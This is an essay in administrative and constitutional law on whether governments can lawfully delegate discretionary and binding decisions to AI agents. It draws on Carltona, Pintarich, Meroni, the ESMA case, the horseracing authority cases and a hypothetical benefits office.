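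The Carltona principle takes its name from a 1943 case in which an official made a wartime decision to requisition a factory, using a power that belonged to a minister. Lord Greene upheld the decision because ministers normally exercise their powers through "responsible officials of the department". Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* explains that the official's act is legally the minister's act, and that no delegation takes place. Courts describe the official as the minister's "alter ego", and the minister remains responsible for what the official does, as FTB Chambers' *Government Powers* (2020) notes.

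If the principle covered AI agents, the tool view would have a firm legal basis in Britain. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) warns them not to assume that it does, or that a statute allowing delegation to a human decision-maker also allows delegation to an automated system. Legislators have often not thought about automation, even when writing modern statutes. Illingworth, in *Medieval institutions*, goes further and argues that the principle cannot manage the problems that arise when algorithms make decisions in a minister's name.

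Their caution seems right, because Lord Greene's phrase refers to *responsible* officials. A minister can treat a civil servant's judgment as her own partly because the civil servant belongs to a hierarchy that she directs and can discipline. An AI agent may follow instructions more reliably than a civil servant, but it is not responsible in that sense.

The principle has limits even among humans. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that Parliament had intended the Secretary of State to decide personally whether to detain someone without trial in Northern Ireland. According to Administrative Law Matters' *Escape from Carltona?*, the court gave weight to the fact that the decision could deprive a person of liberty indefinitely, although earlier judges had doubted that a decision's importance should matter. A minister who must make a decision personally cannot leave it to a senior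 civil servant or an AI agent.

Screening can raise the same problem. Administrative Law Matters describes *Davis*, a 2023 case in which two people asked Australia's immigration minister to use a personal power to help them, and junior officials turned the requests away before the minister saw them. The High Court held that the officials had exceeded their authority. A government could easily regard such screening as clerical work and give it to an AI agent.

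Carltona may be more useful for restraining the use of AI than for justifying it. If a court treats the use of an agent as a transfer of the decision, it can ask whether the minister was entitled to transfer it. The court could answer that question without tracing how the model reached its result, which may be impossible.

### Does a decision need a mind?

Sales also questions whether an automated system's output is legally a "decision" at all. The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows how much can depend on the answer.

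Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. A tax officer discussed the debt with both men, then typed some details into a template for bulk letters. He never read the letter the system produced. In it, the Deputy Commissioner agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by January 30, 2015, a figure that included estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from a bank and paid on time. The office later told him it had issued the letter in error and would cancel only a small part of the interest.

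All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was that the payment would settle the whole debt. But Justices Moshinsky and Derrington ruled against Pintarich because nobody had decided to cancel the interest. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had not yet considered the request, and wrongly believed that he had no authority to grant it.

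Justice Kerr dissented. He thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown a letter by saying it did not match their private thoughts. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would see the letter as a decision. He saw no difference between this case and one in which an official dictates a letter, gets it back with an error, and signs it without checking. He accepted that decisions usually involve a human mental process, but wrote that this "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past."

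The majority thought such situations would seldom arise, but Kerr doubted this because of how much agencies already mixed automated and human decision-making. Pintarich tried unsuccessfully to take the case to Australia's High Court, and the tax office has since adopted the majority's view, according to Sladen Legal's *ATO Decision Impact Statement on Pintarich*.

The case is a limited guide to AI. The software filled in a form letter, and no one suggested that it had evaluated anything. The judges were also interpreting a single power in a tax statute. But the majority's reasoning is a problem for the tool view, because it means the output of an official's tool is not automatically the official's act.

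No official read the food-assistance recipient's file, so under the majority's test perhaps nobody decided to end her benefit, and she could argue that the state must keep paying. The same test would hurt a recipient who had received a letter from the agent saying she owed nothing, since the state could later disown it, as the tax office did. The agency is also better placed to use the argument, because it knows whether anyone read the file and the recipient usually doesn't.

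Kerr's approach protects people who rely on official letters, which seems fairer. It also makes automation easier, because an agency could make a valid decision without any human thinking about it. A person could still challenge that decision on other grounds, such as unfair procedure. But Kerr's definition of a decision can't ensure that humans make certain decisions, and the majority's definition does so only by letting agencies avoid being bound by their own letters.

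### Which category fits which agent

The tool view works as long as an official actually decides each case. If an agent searches the payroll records, flags the gap and drafts a notice, and a caseworker then examines the file and decides, the agent is a tool, however sophisticated it is and whoever built it. Sales also thinks the question of legal power may not be a significant issue when AI only helps an active human decision-maker.

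Problems arise when an AI agent settles individual cases and officials monitor only the overall results. The agent then resembles a contractor, even if the agency built it, because officials set the limits, the agent works within them, and the agency needs enough capable staff to notice and correct mistakes. It would be sensible to adopt the safeguards in the contracting rules for such agents, but those safeguards wouldn't give agencies the legal power to automate the decision.

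*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a register in which each AI agent would be a legal object tied to an identified person or organization. Existing technical systems can confirm that an agent had permission to open a database, but not what legal authority it acted under or who is responsible for it. A register would help establish who is responsible, but not whether that person or organization was entitled to delegate the decision.

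An AI agent does the work of an officer if it has standing authority over a whole program, sets its own approach, and does not answer to an official in each case. The Appointments Clause probably bars giving an agent significant federal authority in this way, because the agent cannot hold the office and no appointed officer is making the decisions.

An agent can also move between categories without any change to its software. If the caseload doubles and caseworkers stop opening the files, the agency has delegated the decisions to the agent without choosing to.

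## Discretion: decisions that no rule settles in advance

Regardless of whether a court treats an AI agent as a tool, a contractor or something like an official, a lot depends on how many choices the agent makes for itself. An agent that adds up a claimant's wages and compares the total with a legal limit takes very little discretion away from the officials it works for, while one that chooses which claimants to excuse for missing a deadline takes away much more. American contracting rules and European Union law both have tests to distinguish these situations, and the tests are fairly similar.

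### Choosing, calculating, finding facts and reading the law

Ministerial tasks, fact-finding and interpretation can look like discretion but are not. Ministerial tasks are the easiest to distinguish, because two competent people should get the same answer. Fact-finding establishes what happened, such as whether someone earned $1,900 in March. The evidence may be poor, and honest people may disagree about it, but there is a true answer. Interpretation settles what a legal text means, such as whether "income" includes a loan from a sister. This can also be hard, but courts treat the question as having a right answer and will decide it themselves.

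Hofmann, writing about EU law, associates discretion mainly with the freedom to choose among several possible consequences. If a member state ignores a European Commission decision on state aid, the Commission "may" take the matter to court, but it doesn't have to. By contrast, EU courts fully review how an authority has interpreted the law. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes a related shift in the United States, where the Supreme Court decided that deferring to agencies' readings of their own statutes gave the agencies too much autonomy.

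A court can correct an agent's misreading of a statute, but if the agent picks the harsher of two lawful outcomes, the court will often find nothing unlawful to correct.

### The discretion test in Policy Letter 11-01

Section 5-1 of Policy Letter 11-01 contains a test for contractors that agencies could apply to AI agents with few changes. Under the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's wording, a function that requires discretion is inherently governmental if:

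1. exercising the discretion commits the government to a course of action;
2. at least two courses of action are open; and
3. existing guidance does not already specify a range of acceptable decisions and also place the choices under meaningful oversight, with final approval by an official whenever necessary.

Almost everything turns on the guidance, which has to do both jobs. If an agency sets a range but never checks the results, the work stays reserved for officials. It also stays reserved if a supervisor reads every decision but nobody has said what an acceptable one would look like. (What makes oversight or approval meaningful is a large question of its own.)

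While the letter was in draft, some commenters wanted agencies to focus more on how much discretion government employees kept than on how much the contractor received. The office told agencies to consider both, and added that time pressure might stop officials from using the authority they had. An official overseeing an AI agent could face the same problem if they were entitled to overrule any of its decisions but had only forty seconds to review each one.

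The letter's example of a range that nobody can write in advance is security work in a volatile, high-risk place. If the responsible official cannot anticipate what the guards will face, she cannot specify how they may respond, and the work may be inherently governmental for that reason. Suppose a guard at a fuel depot sees a truck that isn't slowing down. The driver may be an attacker or may have lost his brakes. The official could write one rule for trucks and another for crowds and still have no rule for a situation that combines them. The guard also can't stop to ask for approval, so the official can't oversee the decision as it is made.

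The reasoning in this example applies wherever nobody can list the acceptable responses in advance, even if no guns are involved, though force raises problems of its own. This complicates the use of AI agents, because agencies want them largely for work that nobody can script. When the steps are known, a fixed program is cheaper and easier to check. The most useful agents will therefore tend to be the ones whose conduct is hardest to specify.

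An office can sometimes avoid this by limiting the range of outcomes and leaving the steps open. For example, it might let an agent search for records by any method, but allow it only to approve the claim or pass it to a caseworker. This would not work for a depot guard, who cannot pass the decision to someone else.

### Meroni: choices that move to somebody else

European law drew a similar line in a case about scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, ran a scheme to even out the prices of imported and domestic scrap. Steel companies paid into a fund, and the High Authority left two companies set up under private law in Brussels to run it. Two Italian steelmakers named Meroni did not pay. In October 1956 the High Authority issued enforceable demands against them, and they went to court, complaining among other things that nobody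 had shown them how the sums were calculated. The High Authority answered that it had not given full reasons because it had delegated the task.

Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, went through the case file and found that the dispute began with discrimination and misuse of power rather than delegation. The Advocate General, who gives the court an independent opinion before it rules, was mainly concerned that companies keep their access to legal protection. He would apparently have accepted the delegation if the High Authority had fixed criteria that a court could review.

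In 1958, the judges held that the High Authority could delegate "clearly defined executive powers", which a court can check strictly against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that would let the delegate carry out economic policy. A wide discretion causes an "actual transfer of responsibility", because the delegate's choices replace those of the body that was supposed to choose. The court annulled the demands.

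The High Authority had kept the power to refuse approval of the Brussels companies' decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union recalled in 2024 that the 1958 court did not think this power was enough to prevent a transfer of responsibility. The American and European tests agree that a veto does not make up for the lack of a defined range.

*Meroni* applies to AI agents better than *Carter Coal*, where the objection was to a conflict of interest. The court in *Meroni* objected to the transfer of discretion itself, whether or not the Brussels companies were greedy or mistaken. The High Authority would have transferred just as much discretion by handing the same choices to a very good machine. The complaint about unexplained sums also resembles complaints about automated benefit notices.

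The court also reasoned that the Community's treaty had divided power among particular institutions, and that this balance was a guarantee for the companies subject to the treaty. This reasoning is harder to apply to a benefits office, which is not a treaty institution. Still, a legislature that gives a decision to an office has chosen who is to make it, and quietly handing the decision to someone else upsets that choice on a smaller scale.

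### ESMA: a looser rule for bounded discretion

The EU relies on specialized agencies, so applying *Meroni* strictly would have made much of the modern EU unworkable. The court relaxed the doctrine in 2014. After the financial crisis, a regulation had let the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) restrict short selling, which is selling shares one does not own to profit if the price falls. The United Kingdom sued, arguing that this power involved a very large discretion of a political nature. European Law Blog's *The legal limits to ‘agencification’ in the EU?* (2014) quotes the Advocate General's worry that agencies might become "uncontrollable centres of arbitrary power".

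The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the power because of the conditions attached to it, according to its press release *Judgment in Case C-270/12 United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014). ESMA could act only against a threat to financial markets or financial stability that had cross-border implications, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consider how far a measure would address the threat, and avoid harming market efficiency out of proportion to the benefits. It also had to consult the EU's systemic risk board, notify national authorities, and review each measure at least every three months. The court found the powers "precisely delineated and amenable to judicial review".

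ESMA must still judge how serious a threat is and whether a ban does more good than harm. Mendes (2016) reads the case as permitting discretionary powers if they are clearly defined and reviewable. Simoncini (2025), in *Eroding Meroni*, sees it as a step in eroding the older doctrine, but not an alarming one, because an agency takes over little responsibility when it works within policy choices the legislature has already made. The result is close to the American test. The government may delegate discretion if it first sets the limits and can check how the discretion is used within them.

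An AI agent is in a weaker position than ESMA, however well an agency defines its task. ESMA is a public body created by legislation, and the court relied partly on people now being able to challenge EU agencies' acts in court. Nobody can sue an AI agent, and a claimant can challenge its output only if the law treats that output as the office's decision, which *Pintarich* shows is not certain.

Two later cases concern the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks. In 2017 it adopted a scheme under which Banco Santander bought Banco Popular for one euro. The court held in 2024 that the scheme had no binding effect until the European Commission endorsed it. The court explained that broad discretion concerns the fundamental issues of a policy area, where the decision-maker has to reconcile aims that sometimes conflict. Simoncini pointed out that this left two models,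 one in which an agency acts alone within conditions and one in which an EU institution must share the decision, and that the choice should depend on how much discretion is involved.

The court partly answered this question in December 2025, in a case about the Latvian bank ABLV and its Luxembourg subsidiary, when it held that the board could decide alone *not* to adopt a scheme. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest December 2025* (2026) gives two main reasons. The board makes fewer judgments when it declines to act, and objective criteria limit all of them. Declining also commits no funds and imposes no concrete measures.

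If a government copied this for AI agents by letting them refuse applications and keeping approvals for people, the result in a benefits office would be close to the worst possible arrangement. A refusal costs the state nothing but may leave the applicant unable to pay her rent. American contracting rules avoid this problem, at least on paper, because the work they reserve for officials includes binding the government *not* to act.

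### A benefits office with three rules

A hypothetical office pays an allowance to people who have lost their jobs. The income limit is fixed at $2,000 a month. A claimant must apply within 30 days of losing the job, but the office must accept a late claim if there was "good cause" for the delay. Under a hardship waiver, the office *may* also pay someone whose income is over the limit if a refusal would cause serious hardship. The office gives all its claims to an AI agent.

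**The income limit.** Comparing the claimant's income with $2,000 is ministerial, and a fixed program could do it. Establishing that income is fact-finding. If the employer's record shows $2,050 and the claimant's pay slips show $1,950, one of them is wrong, and the agent is not free to choose which. But it does have to decide when to stop looking. It could call the employer, ask for a bank statement, or settle for the record it has. The office can deal with most of this by requiring the agent to query any mismatch that would change the result, and by forbidding a refusal based on a single disputed record.

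**Good cause.** Formally, the office has no choice once good cause exists, so a lawyer could describe the decision as interpretation. A woman who spent the month in a hospital would clearly have good cause. But sensible caseworkers would disagree about a man who applied two weeks late because his old employer had promised to send in the form. They would be disagreeing about how much care to expect of someone who has just lost a job. That is a value judgment, and the contracting definition covers value judgments as well as discretion.

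The office could define a range by telling the agent to accept claims up to 60 days late if there is proof of a hospital stay, a death in the family or a mistake by the office, and to send every other explanation to a caseworker. If supervisors also check the results and can reverse them, the agent's part of the work probably passes the test in Policy Letter 11-01.

**The hardship waiver** involves discretion in the full sense. The office may refuse it even when the hardship is real, and has to weigh the claimant's need against its budget and fairness to other people over the limit. These aims conflict much as those in the bank cases do, but on a smaller scale.

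A decision to waive $300 can be minor when many caseworkers share such decisions and major when one AI agent makes them all. The letter's test also refers to a range of decisions about the "overall policy or direction" of an action. A caseworker's single waiver is hardly economic policy, and it sets no direction. If she is strict, that affects only her own files, and the colleague at the next desk may be lenient. An agent decides all the files, so a slight lean toward refusal, repeated ten thousand times, is the office's waiver policy, even though no official adopted it.

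The office can still delegate some waiver decisions. It could let the agent grant waivers, up to a monthly total, to people who are less than $100 over the limit and have medical bills above a stated amount. Officials would make the policy choice when they set those figures, and a person would decide all other cases.

### Discretion that nobody meant to grant

Even with all of this written down, the agent may make choices that the office never intended to give it. Suppose a claimant leaves out a document and the instructions don't say how long to wait for it. A fixed program would stop, or apply a default that a programmer set and others can find and change. The agent, whose goal is to clear the file, carries on. It might set deadlines that nobody authorized it to set, giving one claimant ten days and closing another's file after four because her earlier answers resembled those in abandoned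 claims.

Training can have the same effect, because a model learns its behavior from patterns in examples. Suppose the office trains a model on five years of good-cause decisions and uses it only to sort late claims by their chance of success. If past caseworkers usually accepted car trouble as an excuse from rural claimants but seldom from people in the city, the model will probably rank the rural claims higher. Because the line is long, an engineer then sends every claim that scores below 40 to the back, and some of those claimants give up. The office now has policies on car trouble and on who waits that no official has approved.

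Strictly speaking, discretion is authority, so an AI agent without authority has no discretion, but it still makes choices that the office carries out. Policy Letter 11-01 bars contractors from doing the equivalent, including writing a draft so close to the final product that it effectively preempts the official's decision.

Giving the same output for the same input is not enough to show that a model follows a rule, though a vendor might argue that it is. A caseworker who never accepts car trouble as a reason is consistent too. The test requires guidance that identifies the acceptable decisions beforehand. An official cannot identify them by reading the millions or billions of numbers inside a model, but she can test for them. If she changes only the address on a file and the ranking changes, the agent is relying on something that isn't in the rules.

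### Is there discretion in every task?

One objection is that the test is too broad. Even a translator choosing between two words or a clerk choosing which file to open first exercises discretion. If discretion makes work governmental, agencies could not delegate any work to contractors or machines.

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy accepted the premise but denied that the conclusion follows. It wrote that contractors routinely and properly exercise discretion when they choose their techniques, decide whom to consult and how often to run a test, and emphasize some conclusions over others. None of this is decisive by itself. A contractor may develop options or implement a course of action, as long as an official can override it and it has no authority to decide on the overall course.

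That reasoning mostly settles the cases of the translator and the clerk. It works less well for an investigator, because choices about method can determine the outcome. If the agent decides not to call the hospital, the woman's late claim fails, yet the letter lists whom to consult among the harmless choices. The EU court faced the same difficulty in Banco Popular, where it found the discretionary and technical parts of the scheme "inextricably linked" and refused to separate them when deciding which act the shareholders could challenge. Simoncini argues that complex technical assessments are not neutral and may require value judgments, so the court should stop contrasting political and technical tasks and instead ask whether the legislature has already set the priorities.

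Her question is the better one for AI agents too, because nearly everything they do can look technical. The benefits office could ask whether another competent caseworker, following the same guidance but using a different method, would often reach a different result for this claimant. If so, the method is part of the decision, and the guidance needs to cover it. The objection does show that discretion comes in degrees, but not that the degrees are impossible to tell apart. Agencies already have to do so whenever they hire a consultant.

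### Can instructions turn discretion into rules?

A more troublesome objection is that, if guidance separates delegable work from reserved work, an agency can always make more work delegable by writing more guidance. It could publish 600 pages on good cause. Rules that detailed used to be impractical because caseworkers would never master them, but they are much more practical with an AI agent that can consult every page for every claim.

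Up to a point this is correct, and welcome. When officials write the guidance, they make the choices themselves, earlier and in the open, and claimants with the same excuse get the same answer. The conditions on ESMA's power had a similar effect. But the discretion test therefore can't produce a permanent list of forbidden decisions, because a decision that fails the test today may pass once someone has written guidance for it.

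But drafting cannot settle every case in advance. At the depot gate, events are too varied. In the benefits office, there is a further reason. The legislature could have listed the acceptable excuses, but it used the standard "good cause" so that someone would look individually at the cases it had not thought of.

Imagine a claimant who applies six weeks late because her landlord has been holding her mail over a rent dispute. The 600 pages don't mention landlords. If the agent treats them as complete, it refuses her, and the exception no longer exists for her. The office may add landlords next year, but that won't help her. The office has narrowed the law while appearing only to apply it. It could instead end the list with "or any similar reason", but then somebody would have to use discretion to decide what is similar.

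The argument from unforeseen cases shows that rules can't replace judgment, but it doesn't establish that the judgment must be a person's. A capable agent might consider the landlord story more patiently than a caseworker with ninety files on her desk.

Drawing on the law that governs American agencies, Caputo suggests a way to let AI systems exercise some discretion. He proposes giving them a clear guiding principle for a limited task and requiring them to follow set procedures and give reasons, perhaps with an accountable human making the final decision. He calls the analysis preliminary, and his examples come from AI governance, such as setting the thresholds at which a developer must test its systems for risk. For benefits, this standard would be looser than the one in Policy Letter 11-01. "Excuse people who could not reasonably have applied on time" is a serviceable principle, but it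 hardly specifies a range. The system's reasons would help a claimant to appeal if they were the ones that produced the decision, but nobody can yet guarantee that for a learned model.

The remaining point, from *Meroni*, is about who gets to choose. The legislature decided the cases it could foresee and left the others to the office's officials. If the officials pass those cases on to an agent without the legislature's permission, neither the legislature nor the officials have decided what happens to the woman with the landlord. A legislature could give that permission, but Germany and Finland have instead passed laws that limit the automation of discretionary decisions. Where no law addresses the question, the office can let its agent accept the hospital stays, but a caseworker should decide about the landlord.

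## Binding people outside government: the private nondelegation cases

A decision can bind people outside government even if it involves no discretion. If a claimant earns more than a fixed limit, the clerk must refuse her, but she still loses money through a decision she never agreed to let the clerk make. Lawyers call her a third party. A company binds third parties if it decides what other people must pay for a road, but not if it only paves the road for the government.

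Since the 1930s, American courts have been wary of letting private parties bind others. They have given two reasons, which they haven't always distinguished. The private party's interests may conflict with those of the people it binds, and the government may lack control over what the private party does.

### From coal to telephone bills

The law in *Carter Coal* left wages and hours to the coal industry. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's coal agreed on maximum hours with representatives of more than half of its miners, their agreement bound the other producers in the scheme. Joining was formally voluntary, but the law taxed coal at 15 percent of its price and returned nine-tenths of the tax to producers who joined. The Supreme Court, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The Court contrasted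 the coal companies with officials, whom it presumed to be disinterested, and held that the law violated the smaller producers' right to due process.

Congress tried again in 1937, letting regional boards of producers propose minimum coal prices that a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance" and the commission set the prices. The subordination test comes from this case. The producers still stood to gain from a high minimum price, but government control was enough to make their role acceptable.

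In both coal cases, Congress had given the private parties their role, but in *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), an agency passed on its own authority. A 1996 statute required established local telephone companies to lease parts of their networks to rivals that would be "impaired" without them, and left the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide when rivals would be impaired. The FCC handed many of these decisions to state utility commissions. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agencies, struck this down. It held that an agency may subdelegate to its own subordinates unless Congress has indicated otherwise, but needs authorization from Congress to subdelegate to outsiders.

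The court was concerned that outside decision-makers, in this case state commissions, make it less clear who is accountable and may pursue goals that differ from the agency's and the statute's. Profit was not a concern, because the commissions were public bodies with no telephone service to sell. Outsiders could still gather facts and give advice.

Even if, as Brown reads it, the constitutional doctrine does not cover subdelegation by agencies, an agency still needs some sign under *U.S. Telecom* that Congress meant to allow it. The court did not address how to treat an AI agent, which is neither a subordinate official nor an outside body. The court's concern about diverging goals is a reason to treat one as an outsider, at least where officials can't predict how it will pursue the goals they set. But the court was interpreting statutes, so Congress could authorize subdelegation to AI agents.

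The Supreme Court's most recent decision on subordination was *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for people who would otherwise struggle to get it. A private nonprofit corporation estimates the fund's expenses and projects the companies' revenues. The FCC appoints the corporation's board, approves its budget, can revise its projections and sets the rate that companies pay. Anyone who objects to the corporation's actions can ask the FCC to review them afresh. The Court found the corporation "broadly subordinate" to the FCC, and thought it was enough that the corporation's recommendations needed the FCC's approval, no matter how readily the FCC gave it.

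### Who enforces the rules of horseracing?

In 2020 Congress passed the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act, which gave a private nonprofit corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, the job of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. Four of its nine board members come from the industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees the Authority.

At first, the FTC could reject a proposed rule only if it was inconsistent with the statute or with existing rules. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's views. In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that this made a private body superior to a government agency. Volokh notes that Congress responded within six weeks by letting the FTC repeal, add to and modify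 the Authority's rules. The Fifth Circuit and the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, now agree that the rulemaking is constitutional.

They disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate people, demand records, search premises, fine or ban violators, and ask a court for an order against them. Someone it punishes can appeal to an administrative law judge and then ask the FTC to review the case, and each may consider it afresh.

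The Fifth Circuit held on June 11, 2026 that this review comes too late. Duncan (2026) wrote for the court in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that a private body is subordinate only if the agency can approve, reject or modify its enforcement actions. By the time the FTC sees a case, the Authority has already investigated, searched, charged and fined. The penalty applies at once, even during an appeal, unless the judge or the FTC pauses it. If the accused settles for a smaller fine, the FTC may never review the case.

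Duncan imagined a city that lets a club of car enthusiasts measure speeds with their own radar guns, pull drivers over and issue tickets. The police department and, ultimately, the mayor review the fines. Anyone would still say that the club enforces the speeding laws. The opinion also describes a real case. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer of a veterinarian and found two buckets of a substance banned two weeks earlier, which he had forgotten to clear out. The Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge affirmed, and the FTC declined to take the case. By June 2026 the Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings.

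The same judges rejected the claim that the Authority had a conflict of interest, because the challengers had not shown that its directors stood to gain from regulating competitors. Without finding bias, they struck down the enforcement powers because the FTC lacked control over them.

In *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, decided on December 17, 2025, the Sixth Circuit reached the opposite result. The challengers had brought a facial challenge, an attack on the statute as a whole, so they had to show that no use of it could be valid. The Congressional Research Service explains that the court thought review by a judge, and potentially by the FTC, was enough to make at least some enforcement valid. It also noted that the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before it acts. The court left other objections for people to raise in particular cases.

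Sauer, Shumate and colleagues (2026), lawyers for the federal government, defend this result in *Brief for the Federal Respondents*. They imagine that the Authority watches a video of a race and finds that a jockey struck a horse too often with a riding crop. The FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself, so in their view the Authority has only made a recommendation. But if the jockey's ban starts before anyone at the FTC has seen the video, the Authority has done more than recommend it, even if the FTC later agrees.

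The government's better argument is that the FTC can change the arrangement. On December 19, 2025, two days after the Sixth Circuit ruled, the FTC approved a rule requiring its consent before the Authority issues a subpoena or files an enforcement suit. The Authority said it had never done either. The challengers say that the FTC may not use its rulemaking power to control investigations and that doing so would "rewrite" the statute.

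The Supreme Court has dealt with the dispute several times without settling it. In October 2024 it kept an earlier Fifth Circuit ruling from taking effect, according to SCOTUSblog's *Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority v. National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association*. In June 2025 it told the lower courts to reconsider the cases in light of *Consumers' Research*. After those courts disagreed, the government and the Authority petitioned the Court in August 2026 to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. In September, Supreme Court Report, a website that tracks the Court's docket, listed the government's petition as pending and estimated a 62 percent chance that the Court would take the case. As of early December, the Court doesn't appear to have ruled on the constitutional question.

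The racing company Gulf Coast Racing has asked the Court to consider a different objection, that the Authority's directors exercise federal power without a proper appointment. The Fifth Circuit rejected this objection because it considered the Authority private. In *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Berry (2026) argues that directors who hold government power need the same appointment as federal officers. If Berry is right, Congress can't avoid the appointment rules by giving an officer's job to a private body, and it would be odd if an agency could avoid them by giving the job to software.

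### A broker's expulsion

The D.C. Circuit took a narrower approach to private enforcement in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA is a private nonprofit that regulates brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It began a fast-track proceeding to expel Alpine for allegedly violating an earlier order. A brokerage generally has to belong to FINRA to deal with the public, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it.

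The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to ask for review had passed. A firm that has already closed gains little from winning its appeal a year later. But the court let FINRA go ahead with its own hearing. The ruling was preliminary, so the court decided only that Alpine was likely to succeed on this point.

*Alpine* is a better model for AI agents than either horseracing decision because the court distinguished between steps in the process. A private body could investigate and reach a conclusion, but a penalty that no later decision could undo had to wait for government review. An agency could apply the same distinction to an AI agent without deciding whether the agent "enforces" the law.

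### Is there a private nondelegation doctrine?

Volokh disputes the assumption behind all of this, that the Constitution contains a special rule about private delegates. By his count, the Supreme Court has upheld private delegations at least four times under the ordinary nondelegation doctrine, and has never used that doctrine to strike one down. He reads *Carter Coal* as a case about bias, which due process forbids in public officials as well. For instance, judges may not take a share of the fines from defendants they convict.

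On this view, each objection to a delegation has its own remedy. If Congress has given away too much power, it can add an intelligible principle. If the recipient lacks a proper appointment, the government can appoint someone properly. If the recipient has a financial interest, the government can change how it pays the recipient. Private delegates may be biased more often than officials, but Volokh treats that as an empirical question.

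*Consumers' Research*, decided two years after Volokh's article, makes the article's title a little harder to defend, because the Court did ask whether the private corporation was subordinate. But the Court upheld the arrangement, and Volokh's central point survives. Nobody has shown that a delegation is unlawful just because the delegate is private. Likewise, a critic of delegating a decision to an AI agent has to explain what goes wrong when the agent decides, beyond the fact that it is not part of the government.

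The remedies also show that these cases determine who must have the final say when a private party takes part in a decision, and that they place few subjects completely off limits. After *Carter Coal*, Congress turned to minimum prices and gave a commission the final say. After the first horseracing ruling, it left the Authority to propose the same rules and gave the FTC power to change them. The courts accepted both changes.

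An agency can't appoint an AI agent to office, so officials would have to take back any significant federal authority that the agent held.

Volokh's distinctions also matter because due process binds the states, while the federal nondelegation doctrine and the Appointments Clause don't. A state that uses an agent to run food assistance therefore has to worry about bias and unfair procedure under the federal Constitution, but about delegation mainly under its own constitution.

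### The Texas factors

Texas has one of the more detailed state tests for private delegations. In the 1990s its legislature let cotton growers set up a foundation to wipe out the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton. If a region's growers voted to take part, the foundation could charge all of them, including those who had voted no. In *Texas Boll Weevil Eradication Foundation v. Lewellen* (1997), the Texas Supreme Court struck down the arrangement under the state constitution and set out eight questions for judging such delegations. The table applies them to the invented food-assistance agent.

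| The Texas court's question | The food-assistance agent |
|---|---|
| Does a state agency or another branch of government meaningfully review what the delegate does? | Only if the recipient appeals, and only after her payments stop |
| Do the people affected have adequate representation in the decision? | No, because she first hears of it from the notice |
| Does the delegate only make rules, or does it also apply the law to individuals? | It applies the law to individuals |
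| Does it have a financial or personal interest that may conflict with its public role? | The agent has no bank account, but its vendor does |
| Can it define crimes or impose criminal penalties? | No |
| Is the delegation narrow in duration, extent and subject? | It covers one program, but every file and with no end date |
| Does the delegate have special qualifications or training for the task? | Nobody knows until the state tests it on real files |
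| Has the legislature given it sufficient standards? | Yes for income limits, but probably not for how much evidence it must gather |

The agent does badly on the first three questions and clearly passes only the one about crime. An agency could keep the agent and improve several answers by requiring an official to review each case first, giving the recipient a chance to explain the gap in her income, and ending the arrangement after a year unless somebody renews it. The court weighed the answers together instead of requiring a pass on every question, which makes the test flexible but its results hard to predict.

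Mistakes are harder to notice when a private body applies the law to one person than when it writes a rule. Everyone affected by a bad rule can see it and complain together, but a person wronged by an individual decision may be the only one who knows that something went wrong. Agencies want AI agents mostly for individual decisions.

### Does an algorithm have interests?

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, gave the best-known argument that nondelegation law leaves room for machine learning. They pointed out that an algorithm lacks the self-interest that made the coal companies' power so objectionable. They also argued that agencies can meet the intelligible principle test because someone has to give a learning algorithm a mathematical objective. Even if a statute tells an official to act in the public interest, a programmer has to define success precisely enough for a computer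 to measure it.

The argument works well for the systems it was mainly meant to cover. Suppose a city trains a model to predict which restaurants will fail a health inspection. Officials choose what the model predicts and how heavily to penalize a missed violation compared with a wasted visit. The model has no stake in the restaurant business, and anyone can read the objective that officials set.

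Coglianese and Lehr's argument fits agents built on large language models less well. A developer trains the model using objectives that the agency did not choose and may never see. The agency then adds instructions in ordinary language, such as "resolve overpayments fairly and promptly". Such an instruction is about as vague as the statutes they contrasted with algorithms. It may still be an intelligible principle, since courts accept very broad ones, but it lacks the mathematical precision that made their argument distinctive.

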